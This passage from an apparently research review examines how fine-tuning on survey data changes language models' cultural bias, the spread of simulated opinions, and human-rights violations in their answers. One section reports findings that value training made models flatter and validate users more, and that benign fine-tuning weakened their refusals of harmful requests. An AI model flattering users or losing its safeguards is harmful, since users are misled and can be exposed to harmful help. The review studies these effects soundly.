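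Some of what the model learned depended on the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, Llama 3's assistant version lost 11% to 13% of its gain on new questions and 26% to 32% on familiar ones. These figures use Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The larger loss on familiar questions suggests the model had partly memorised which letters were popular. Anyone repeating the method could shuffle the options during training as well.

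Even after fine-tuning, the models' predictions differed less between countries than people's answers do. Fine-tuning slightly increased the differences between countries for the base version of Llama 3 and reduced them for the assistant version, so that both versions ended up with about the same amount of variation. A model can therefore improve its average score and still predict answers for Ethiopia and Greece that are too similar. Cao and colleagues advise caution about using language models to simulate surveys, with or without fine-tuning.

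### A larger dataset from one country

Suh and colleagues tested how much more a larger dataset would help. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of 22 groups of Americans defined by region, education, sex, race, income, politics or religion. This gives about 70,000 question-group pairs. They tested four base models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

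Compared with the best prompt for each model, training reduced the average distance by 32% to 40% on the Pew questions and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey, according to the main results table. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 46%. For the best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the distance on the Pew questions fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Giving every option the same probability would give a distance of 0.178. Because surveys question a limited number of people, even a second random draw from the same respondents would differ from the first by about 0.031. Training therefore closed roughly 40% of the gap between Llama 3's prompted distance and 0.031.

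The model also did better on groups it had not trained on. SubPOP's training data contains no results by age, yet the smaller Llama 2 improved from 0.185 to 0.096 for Americans aged 18 to 29 and from 0.195 to 0.115 for those aged 65 and over. The model also learned to use the description of the group. After training, but not before, the distance between its predictions for one level of education and the answers of people at another grew as the two levels grew further apart, as it does between real groups.

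These results support the training method, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work outside the United States. All the respondents were American, and only the labels for the age groups were new to the model. Young Americans are also Southerners, Democrats, Protestants or college graduates, so their opinions had already contributed to the training data through those groups. A model trained on 46 countries has no comparable source of information about Ethiopians. The African results from Cao and colleagues are therefore better evidence about new populations, even though their dataset is only a tenth of the size.

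SubPOP also indicates how much data the method needs. Training on a random quarter of the data gave the three smaller models 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Extrapolating the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that a dataset 25 times as large would bring one of these models, Mistral 7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07. No survey programme could easily provide that much data for Jordan or Libya. But a country with only a few hundred good questions might still get a worthwhile share of the benefit, if the trend holds there too.

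### A correction for Americans that made Chinese answers worse

Training on many groups at once pushes a model to distinguish between them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested an approach that needs less data, training a model only on answers from the groups it represents worst. The researchers wrote 63 personas for people in China, Slovakia and the United States, each with a sex, age group and level of education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was not in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. The only test question was how important God is in the person's life, from 1 to 10, and each model answered it 100 times for every persona.

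The three models were Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3. None did best on its home country or, in Bielik's case, on Slovakia. Qwen did worst on Chinese people. More than half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, but Qwen usually answered 7 or 8 for them.

The researchers fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen on the five personas each model had represented worst. Bielik's five were all Americans aged 18 to 64. For one, a man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, Bielik had answered 5 about 90% of the time, whereas 37% of such men in the survey answered 10. The training data contained 1,180 pairs, each made up of a question and the group's most common answer, with all questions about religion removed. Training took less than 14 minutes on one processor.

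For the five American personas, the distance from real answers fell by an average of 16.8%. The effect on everyone else was very uneven:

| Personas | Number | Average change in distance | Closer | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans in the training data | 5 | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| Other Americans | 12 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Slovaks | 23 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | 23 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

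Before training, the five personas Bielik represented worst were all American. After training, they were all Chinese, four aged 65 or over and one aged 50 to 64. The average distance across all 63 personas rose by about 6%, so training made the model slightly less accurate overall.

The researchers take the improvement as a sign that Bielik learned something about Americans from their other answers and applied it to religion. The results for other groups suggest a simpler explanation, that Bielik learned to give higher numbers to everyone. That would improve its answers for Slovaks, whose average is close to the American one (6.4 and 6.7), and worsen them for the Chinese, whose average is 2.8. If the model had learned about Americans in particular, it should also have improved on the other 12 American personas, but it improved on only half.

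This can happen because the loss is calculated only on Americans. Raising every answer lowers the loss just as well as raising only the American ones, and nothing in the training data penalises the resulting errors for China. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for worse results on other groups. Including Chinese and Slovak answers in the training data would have a similar effect, because the model could then reduce its loss only by varying its answers by country.

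Fine-tuning failed for Qwen. After training on 1,003 answers from Chinese groups, its distance from the five Chinese personas rose by an average of 13.9%, while its answers for 15 of the 17 American personas improved. The study suggests that Qwen's small size and its post-training may have interfered with the training. Both models may also have mainly learned which numbers people tend to choose on other scales, where a high number can mean something quite different from religious belief.

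This study is small, with one test question, one prompt wording, three countries and two fine-tuned models. The 16.8% figure is based on five personas, and the study had no comparison model trained on scrambled answers. This is not enough evidence to conclude that fine-tuning always moves bias from one group to another. But the average change for the 58 personas outside Bielik's training data was not statistically significant, and reporting only that average would have hidden that the Chinese results got worse, so developers who train on some groups need to check the others separately.

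### Surveys combined with descriptions of daily life

The studies described so far tested models on further survey questions. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether survey training helps with a different task, judging whether a text is offensive by a culture's standards. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, including Arab (Iraq and Jordan), Bengali, Korean, Turkish and American. The training data came from the World Values Survey and included reworded copies of the questions. The test used 68,607 texts that people had already labelled as offensive or not.

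Scores on this task range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of offensive texts a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a text offensive. Survey training raised the average score of the base version of Llama 3.1 from 23.8 to 27.2. Part of this gain came from following instructions better, since the share of unusable replies fell from 20% to 15%. The assistant version did not improve on its original score of 30.0, even though its share of unusable replies fell from 21% to 11%.

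If the Korean adapter had learned something specific to Korea, it should judge Korean texts better than the Turkish or German adapters do. The researchers measured this with a distinctiveness score:

D = (1/n) × Σ (M_ii / max_j M_ji)

M_ji is the score of culture j's adapter on texts from culture i, and n is the number of cultures. A result of 1 means that each culture's own adapter was the best for its texts. With survey data alone, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.76, so each culture's own adapter scored on average 76% as high as the best adapter. For many cultures, an adapter trained on another culture's survey answers scored higher. The researchers conclude that survey training alone tends to make the model represent cultures as more alike.

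They then supplemented the survey data with Wikipedia articles about each culture's history and customs, and with NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them, such as how to treat older people at a formal gathering. They also tested the models' factual knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects such as mathematics and biology. The table gives results for the assistant versions of three models.

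| Model | Measure | Surveys only | With Wikipedia | With NormAd | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Distinctiveness | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| | Offensiveness | 29.6 | 31.2 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| | Factual questions | 42.8 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Distinctiveness | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| | Offensiveness | 39.2 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 37.9 |
| | Factual questions | 45.3 | 47.1 | 55.2 | 64.9 |
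| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Distinctiveness | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| | Offensiveness | 48.1 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 44.1 |
| | Factual questions | 68.3 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues write that the narratives consistently made the adapters more distinct, but their results support this only when NormAd alone was added to the surveys. That raised the score for all three models, substantially for Llama and slightly for the others. Adding Wikipedia instead lowered the score for two models, and adding both sources never raised it. NormAd may have helped more than Wikipedia because a description of how people behave at a dinner is closer to the task of judging a remark than a number on a ten-point scale is.

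The effect on factual knowledge is harder to interpret. Llama's assistant version scored 45.4 on the factual questions before any training and 42.8 after survey training. The base version scored 35.1 before training, and afterwards its score ranged from 19.7 with the Turkish adapter to 48.7 with the Bengali one. Turkish opinions about family or religion should not affect a biology question, so the training clearly disturbed something, though perhaps not knowledge. When the researchers trained Gemma on NormAd without survey data, its score fell to 8.1, far below the 25 or so that random guessing would achieve with four options. Lost knowledge alone should not push the score below that level, so Gemma was probably failing to give its answers in a usable form. The researchers also suspect that it had become worse at following instructions. Either lost knowledge or a lost answer format is bad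 for users, but a developer could correct the format much more easily.

### From questionnaire answers to advice

A model that predicts Indonesian survey answers well may not give sound advice to someone in Jakarta who asks how to care for an ageing parent. In Cao and colleagues' method, the loss depends only on the letter that follows a survey question, not on how the model writes a paragraph, what it assumes about families or which options it mentions. Training could leave these unchanged or alter them in unintended ways. Cao and colleagues state that their models are suitable only for predicting survey answers, and that their results do not show whether such training reduces bias in general use.

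Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to a model's other behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' answers to questionnaires designed for people with what the models write in response to everyday dilemmas and chat messages, and finds the questionnaires misleading. If a model's stated values are a poor guide to its advice before fine-tuning, better survey answers afterwards are weak evidence that its advice has improved.

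Training on values can change what a model writes, at least when the training data consists of conversations. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of replies in which only one expressed a particular value, such as honesty, empathy or fairness, and trained open models to prefer that reply. They did this for 15 values, then examined the models' writing on 212 political issues. The chosen value appeared more often, but so did related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer in response to harmful requests. Training on any of the values, even those with no obvious connection to friendliness, made the models sound more human and made them validate and flatter the user more.

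These models learned from whole replies, which resemble the writing in the test much more than a single-letter survey answer does, so survey training may not have the same effects. But the study does show that changing one of a model's values can change others. An adapter that makes a model's answers more traditional or more religious could also have this effect.

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of harmful requests a Llama model refused fell by 19 percentage points after fine-tuning on correct advice. For a Qwen model, the share fell by 31 points when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning the drop was small enough to be chance. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, and they did not use survey data. Still, refusals are easy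 to test before and after any fine-tuning, and a developer who checks only survey accuracy would miss a change of this size.

The offensiveness test by Adilazuarda and colleagues comes closer to the question, because it uses survey training and measures something other than survey answers. Its results are not encouraging for training on surveys alone, but classifying a text is a very different task from advising a person. A more direct test could use requests for advice like the ones Pourdavood made from survey questions. A developer would give them to the same model before and after survey training, with the user's country stated, and ask people from that country to judge the replies without knowing which version wrote them. It would also help to train another copy on the same questions with the countries' answers swapped at random. If Indonesians liked that copy's advice as much as the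 correctly trained model's, the improvement would have come from the extra training rather than from anything the model had learned about Indonesia.

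## How training narrows the range of opinion within a country

Fine-tuning on survey answers can make a model better at predicting what Nigerians think while making its simulated Nigerians agree with one another far more than real Nigerians do. Neither the national average nor the share of answers the model gets right will show this. A firm using such a model to simulate 600 Nigerian customers could get nearly the same answers from all of them.

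### Why accuracy favours the commonest answer

Suppose that 50% of a country's people choose answer 1 to a question, 30% choose answer 2 and 20% choose answer 3. A model that knows only a person's country has to predict that person's answer. If it always says 1, it is right 50% of the time, and its spread ratio is 0. If it picks answers at random in exactly the right proportions, its spread ratio is 1, but it is right only when its pick happens to match the person's answer:

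0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

The model that reproduces the population perfectly therefore scores 12 points lower than the one that shows no disagreement. This conflict arises whatever the shares are, because the sum of their squares never exceeds the largest share. More information about each person reduces the conflict but removes it only if it fully determines the person's answer.

A model can match national averages well and still produce too narrow a range of opinion within each country. In Chuyao Wang's simulation of 30 European countries, naming the country helped a model rank the national averages, but the spread ratio within countries was only about 0.6. A repeat run showed that 95% of the variation within countries was random difference between runs, so almost none of it reflected differences between respondents.

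### Sixteen models and twelve countries

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, published in September 2026, Rojin Ziaei of Georgetown University measured both the accuracy and the spread of models' answers. Ziaei tested eleven models as released and five versions fine-tuned on the World Values Survey. The test set held 10,000 answers from real respondents in five WEIRD countries and seven others. For each answer, the model read a persona of about 60 words and had to predict the number that person chose. The persona stated the person's age, sex, country and religion, and described how traditional, trusting and socially active they were.

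The six test questions covered the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. The fine-tuned models had trained on 15 other questions. Ziaei calculated the spread ratio separately for each country and question, then averaged the results.

Always giving the most common answer to each question is right 52.6% of the time. Always giving the most common answer in each country is right 63.2% of the time, with a spread ratio of zero. No model with personas reached 63.2%, although the country-based method has a slight advantage because Ziaei compiled its answers from the test answers themselves. GPT-4o, at 52.8%, was the only one of the eleven supplied models to beat 52.6%.

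Ziaei followed one model, Tulu 3, through its training to see when the spread disappears. Tulu 3 is an assistant built on the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, and its developer has released a copy from each stage of post-training. Ziaei also fine-tuned one of these copies on the survey.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread ratio | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
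| After instruction tuning (example conversations) | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training (better and worse replies) | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable problems | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained copy, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread of opinion within a country and added only 0.9 points of accuracy. It also created a gap between WEIRD and other countries that the base model didn't have. Survey training then added 8.2 points, making the model the most accurate of the 16, but it narrowed the spread further and widened the gap.

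Going back to the base model would also bring back its larger errors. Its answers missed the respondents' real answers by an average of 1.12 scale points, compared with 0.93 after instruction tuning. They also varied more than people's do, and some of that variety was probably error. The base model needed a different prompt format because it had never been trained on conversations, and this may account for part of the drop from 1.22 to 0.59.

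Survey training brought the model's answers closer to people's overall, even though the model's answers became less varied. The average Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers fell from 0.69 to 0.55 scale points.

### High accuracy for Nigeria, with almost no variety

The survey-trained model's results differed greatly between countries:

| Country | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Spread the personas can explain |
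|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Australia | 57.5% | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Germany | 56.9% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
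| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model is more accurate for Nigerians than for Americans, but it keeps 11% of the variation in opinion among Nigerians, compared with 73% among Americans.

The last column gives a fairer standard than 1 for a model that makes a single best guess about each person. People with the same persona still disagree, and a single guess leaves that disagreement out. The variance of the answers, Var(Y), has two parts:

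Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | persona]) + E[Var(Y | persona)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the average answer across personas, and the second is the average variance among people who share a persona. A predictor that always gave the average answer for a persona would have a spread ratio of √(Var(E[Y | persona]) / Var(Y)). Ziaei estimated this ratio from the survey and got 0.31 on average.

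By this standard, a spread ratio of 0.28 for Indonesia is about what the personas can explain. For Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model's answers left out even differences that the personas describe. For the WEIRD countries, its answers varied about twice as much as the personas can explain, so a ratio of 0.8 does not mean that they accurately reflected Australians' opinions. The model may have given too much weight to small differences between personas.

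The most extreme case was the question about wife-beating, where the model and GPT-4o both answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents who answered it. This matched 79% of their answers, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Ziaei suggests that the models had learned the socially desirable answer. Britain's survey left this question out, which partly explains why Britain has the highest spread ratio in the table. But on the importance of family, nearly nine in ten people gave the same answer, so a model that gave it every time misrepresented few of them.

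With only six questions, one such result can change a country's figure considerably. The personas are also unusual because they already describe the respondent's values. Answers about women leaders and homosexuality even contributed to one of the value scores behind the personas, although the trade-off between accuracy and spread remained when those two questions were removed. The gap between WEIRD and other countries also depended on the model, so post-training doesn't always narrow the range of opinion more for non-Western countries. The gap was at most 0.08 for the supplied version of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 and stayed small after survey training, but it was between 0.20 and 0.43 for every other post-trained model.

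### Flattened groups and the stage that flattens them

An earlier study found a similar loss of variety when models answered as Americans. Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. People and models answered open questions on topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America, with 100 answers from each source for each group. On nearly every measure of diversity, the models' answers were more alike than the people's. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only about three.

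People categorised their own answers, while GPT-3.5 categorised the models' answers, which could have affected that count. But comparisons of the texts themselves gave the same result. For instance, models playing non-binary people often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored, while real non-binary participants pointed out that they do not all use the same pronouns.

Some personas also sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it talked about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training text in which outsiders comment on such groups.

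Their explanation for the lack of variety is less convincing. They argue that models lose the less common answers because they learn to produce the likeliest text. But training on text prediction rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, and Ziaei's base model showed no narrowing. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their assistant versions in three model families. The assistants matched distributions of human answers less well on every dataset.

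Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show the problem with a simpler task. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of attempts. On opinion questions, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. The researchers also told several open models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. For the OLMo 2 model, the total variation distance from those probabilities was 0.24 before post-training and 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the first, second and third stages. Further training on computer code, without instructions, caused no such increase in another model.

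In Tulu 3, nearly all the loss came at the first stage, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. The two studies used different tests, which may explain the difference, but the training data may matter too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of a later OLMo model and found that the same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data.

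*SimBench* (2025) reports that instruction tuning improves simulations where people largely agree and worsens them where they disagree. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found narrowing in ordinary statistical predictors as well as in language models, as Ziaei's calculation for personas would suggest. When the researchers removed models' safety training, the spread increased slightly for one model (from 0.85 to 0.90) and fell sharply for another (from 0.67 to 0.45), so safety training does not generally explain the narrowing.

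### Repairs that fell short

Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, is the easiest fix to try. Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 for two survey-trained models. The spread ratio of the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and only 3.7% of its answers changed. Qwen's ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but its Wasserstein distance stayed the same.

Temperature has so little effect because the model scores its favoured answer so far above the others. If the scores for two answers differ by Δ, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is e^(Δ/T). Jang and colleagues measured gaps of more than 14 on some of their tasks, which makes the top answer over a million times as probable as the next at a temperature of 1. A gap of 14 would need a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, to produce a 70/30 split, but GPT-4o's maximum is 2. In Wang and colleagues' study,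 GPT-4 produced nonsense at 1.4, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more probable. One version rewarded Qwen for giving the respondent's exact answer and penalised it more for larger errors. This had almost no effect, with accuracy going from 38.4% to 38.6% and the spread ratio from 0.73 to 0.70. Ziaei attributes this to people with the same persona giving different answers, so that the rewards do not push the model in a consistent direction.

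The other version calculated the reward for each answer by dividing its share in the respondent's country by the share of the most common answer. With the example's shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the three answers would earn 1, 0.6 and 0.4. A model that gave them in the right proportions would earn an average of 0.76, while one that always gave the most common answer would earn 1. As expected, Qwen's accuracy rose to 47.5%, and its spread ratio fell to 0.21. Jang and colleagues propose rewarding whole groups of answers instead, which could favour the right proportions, but they have not tested this.

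In Ziaei's last attempt, the survey-trained Tulu 3 answered 95% of the questions and a Qwen model without survey training answered the rest. On test answers that Ziaei had not used to choose these proportions, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, but accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

Even that modest gain may overstate the improvement, because a few odd answers can raise the spread. Suppose a model answers 1 to the wife-beating question for 95% of Nigerians and 5 for a random 5%. The standard deviation of its answers is 4 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.87. The real figure for Nigeria is 1.99, so the spread ratio is 0.44, compared with 0 if the model answered 1 for everyone, even though the random answers carry no information about which Nigerians disagree or why. The Qwen model that supplied the extra variety was right only 39% of the time.

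Changing the prompt can make a model's answers more varied, but the resulting spread may not be realistic. Ziaei told GPT-4o to answer as one randomly chosen person who fitted the persona, which raised its spread ratio from 0.61 to 0.68. When GPT-4o instead stated the probability of each answer and a program drew one at random, the ratio rose to 1.34. The spread was realistic on wife-beating (1.02) but twice the real spread on the importance of family. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, though some loss is unavoidable when a model stops giving the most common answer. The Wasserstein distance improved from 0.63 to 0.57.

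In Jang and colleagues' test on 100 American opinion questions, GPT-4o matched the real answers more closely when it estimated the distribution of answers for the whole population than when it answered as 100 different people. The total variation distance from the real answers was 0.22 for the direct estimates and 0.46 for the personas. For users who need separate respondents, varying the order of the options, the wording and the position of the persona reduced the distance to 0.36.

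### Training that restores variety

The best evidence that fine-tuning itself can restore variety comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. If p_i is the share of people who choose answer i, the probability of a match is:

C = Σ p_i²

If people in a country split 50%, 30% and 20% across three answers, the chance that two of them give the same answer, C, is 0.38. A model that gives those answers with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% has a C of 0.815, so its answers match 2.1 times as often as people's do.

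The researchers trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on individual answers to two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, with the highest on the World Values Survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. The models also learned which answers people choose, not just how often people agree. With all the training data, the median total variation distance fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11.

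Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the human and model values of C cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on people's answers reduces that divergence, so with enough data the variety of the model's answers must approach the human level. With too little data, it can move further from that level. One model started with a ratio of 0.99 on an American survey and reached 2.22 early in training before recovering.

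This seems to contradict Ziaei's results, but the two studies trained and questioned their models differently. Skobelev and colleagues trained on each person's answer and used the probabilities of all the options. Ziaei's most accurate model learned to prefer a respondent's answer to someone else's, which does not teach it what share of people gives each answer, and the main results use only its most probable reply. Ziaei also trained Qwen directly on people's answers (spread ratio 0.68) but tested higher temperatures only on the preference-trained models. Sampling from the directly trained version might have recovered much more of the spread.

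The positive result also has limits. A median over thousands of question and demographic group combinations could hide a failure in one country, and the held-out test used new respondents, which is an easier test than using a new country. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning a model on an earlier round of a survey helped it predict which new questions would divide people most, but the model still underestimated how much people would disagree.

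Sorensen and colleagues' method, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on a wide range of datasets in which many answers are valid, including opinions, preferences and random draws. It does not need survey data on the target question. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers (lower is better) on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions that the researchers kept out of training.

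| Model | Base | Usual assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Spectrum Tuning avoided the damage that the usual post-training does and slightly improved on two of the base models. Its models usually scored lower than ordinary assistants on tests of general ability, so a developer might need one model for simulating surveys and another for conversation.

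A model's simulated respondents can disagree as much as real people do, but in different ways. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested recent models on American political surveys. With ordinary personas, GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the party line on almost everything. The spread ratio within each party was 0.41, and answers on unrelated issues were 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's.

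Adding randomness weakened those correlations but made the simulated people inconsistent. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8.1% of the time. Personas based on the open model Qwen 3.8, with variety added through temperature, instructions or life stories, switched 15% to 18% of the time. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona a lasting level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and issues on which it departed from its party. They then adjusted the answers to match each party's totals among a separate half of the survey's respondents. These personas switched sides 7.4% of the time, and the correlations between their answers were much closer to those of real people than were the correlations for ordinary personas made equally consistent.

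The method worked less well on GPT-6.1 Sol. Once the researchers had matched the party totals, telling that model that people hold mixed views gave more realistic correlations than the method did. The method also relies on the two American parties to define a typical opinion. A version for Nigeria would need different groups, perhaps based on religion or region, and survey totals for each.

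## Deciding what a correction is for, and when to ask people instead

WEIRD bias can harm both a firm that simulates Nigerian customers and a Nigerian woman who asks an assistant how to settle a quarrel with her brother, but they need different corrections. The firm needs its simulated customers to disagree with one another about as much as real Nigerians do. An opinion drawn at random from the national distribution would be no use to the woman.

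The firm wants the model to match the share of Nigerians who would choose each answer to its questionnaire. Those shares are facts, so a good correction brings the model closer to them, whatever anyone thinks of the opinions. No survey can settle what the assistant should aim for, because what most Nigerians think about family quarrels does not determine what a good adviser would tell this woman. People who agree that assistants have a Western default still disagree about what should replace it.

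### What a Western default does to other people's writing

*Culturally-attuned AI* proposes that AI systems learn values from the culture they operate in instead of following a universal code, because behaviour acceptable in one culture may not be in another. The case for changing the default is stronger if the default affects what people do, and an experiment on writing suggests that it can.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in one country all their lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them. The first food it suggested was always pizza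 or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity in meaning and style from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure with a maximum of 1. Indians' writing moved further towards unaided American writing (0.22 standard deviations) than Americans' writing moved towards Indian writing (0.12). A simple program could tell whether an email's writer was Indian or American for 83% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them, where always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Details also disappeared. One Indian writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who had suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

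Some of this was general blandness, since Americans' texts also became more like one another. Indians also let the tool write more of their text than Americans did (53% against 42%), which may explain part of the difference in direction. There is little evidence that the suggestions changed people's actual preferences. Among Indians, 3 of the 24 without suggestions chose Christmas as their festival, as did 5 of the 36 with them. The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. The researchers' claim that Americans benefited more is based on the gain per accepted suggestion.

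The experiment also shows a limit of country prompts, since someone using autocomplete in an email program has nowhere to write one. Tao and colleagues point out that many people have to use English at work but would like to express their own values in it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that autocomplete tools ask users for writing samples or a short profile. GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the preceding text made the setting clear, so a little context might correct much of the problem.

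*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot to test whether people work better with a model from their own culture. With a matched model, users produced more useful solutions to local problems, though not more original ones. Matching did not help with global problems. A field study based on reports from employees and their supervisors gave the same results.

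If the matched model helps only with local problems, the benefit could come from its knowledge of local conditions as easily as from shared values. Tan and colleagues also found that each company's models largely reflected the values of its home culture, but in the later comparison of ten Chinese and ten American models, both groups answered more like Americans. A company in Shanghai therefore cannot assume that a Chinese model will be a good cultural match.

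### When a correction copies local prejudice

An assistant fitted to a country's majority also adopts that majority's views about people with less power. When the World Values Survey asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan said it never is. A model should be able to report this result to a researcher, but an assistant that adopts the majority view could tell a woman in Dushanbe that her husband may have been justified in beating her.

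Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia cite these figures in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), where they also try to measure the danger. They put World Values Survey questions to five models. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's, then correlated that ranking with the countries' ranking on each of the five WEIRD traits. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or a regional charter, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them judged that it did. The table's first row averages the correlations for the five traits, and the other rows give the share of answers that violated each document.

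| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with WEIRD traits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights. Some answers were ugly. BLOOM and Llama 3 agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and BLOOM and GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

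The 2% to 4% difference appears only when the less WEIRD models are compared with GPT-4. Under the Universal Declaration, violation rates averaged 14.3% for the other two models in the more WEIRD group and 14.8% for the two less WEIRD models. GPT-3.5 had the most violations of any model under the Southeast Asian declaration. GPT-4 had the fewest under every document, but it differed from the other models in many ways besides its resemblance to WEIRD countries.

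The judging was also unreliable for differences this small. The judges agreed with people's classifications on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but since only about 14% of answers counted as violations, a judge that never found one would have been right about 86% of the time. Some of the answers counted as violations reported an abuse without endorsing it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", and the judges counted that as a violation of political rights.

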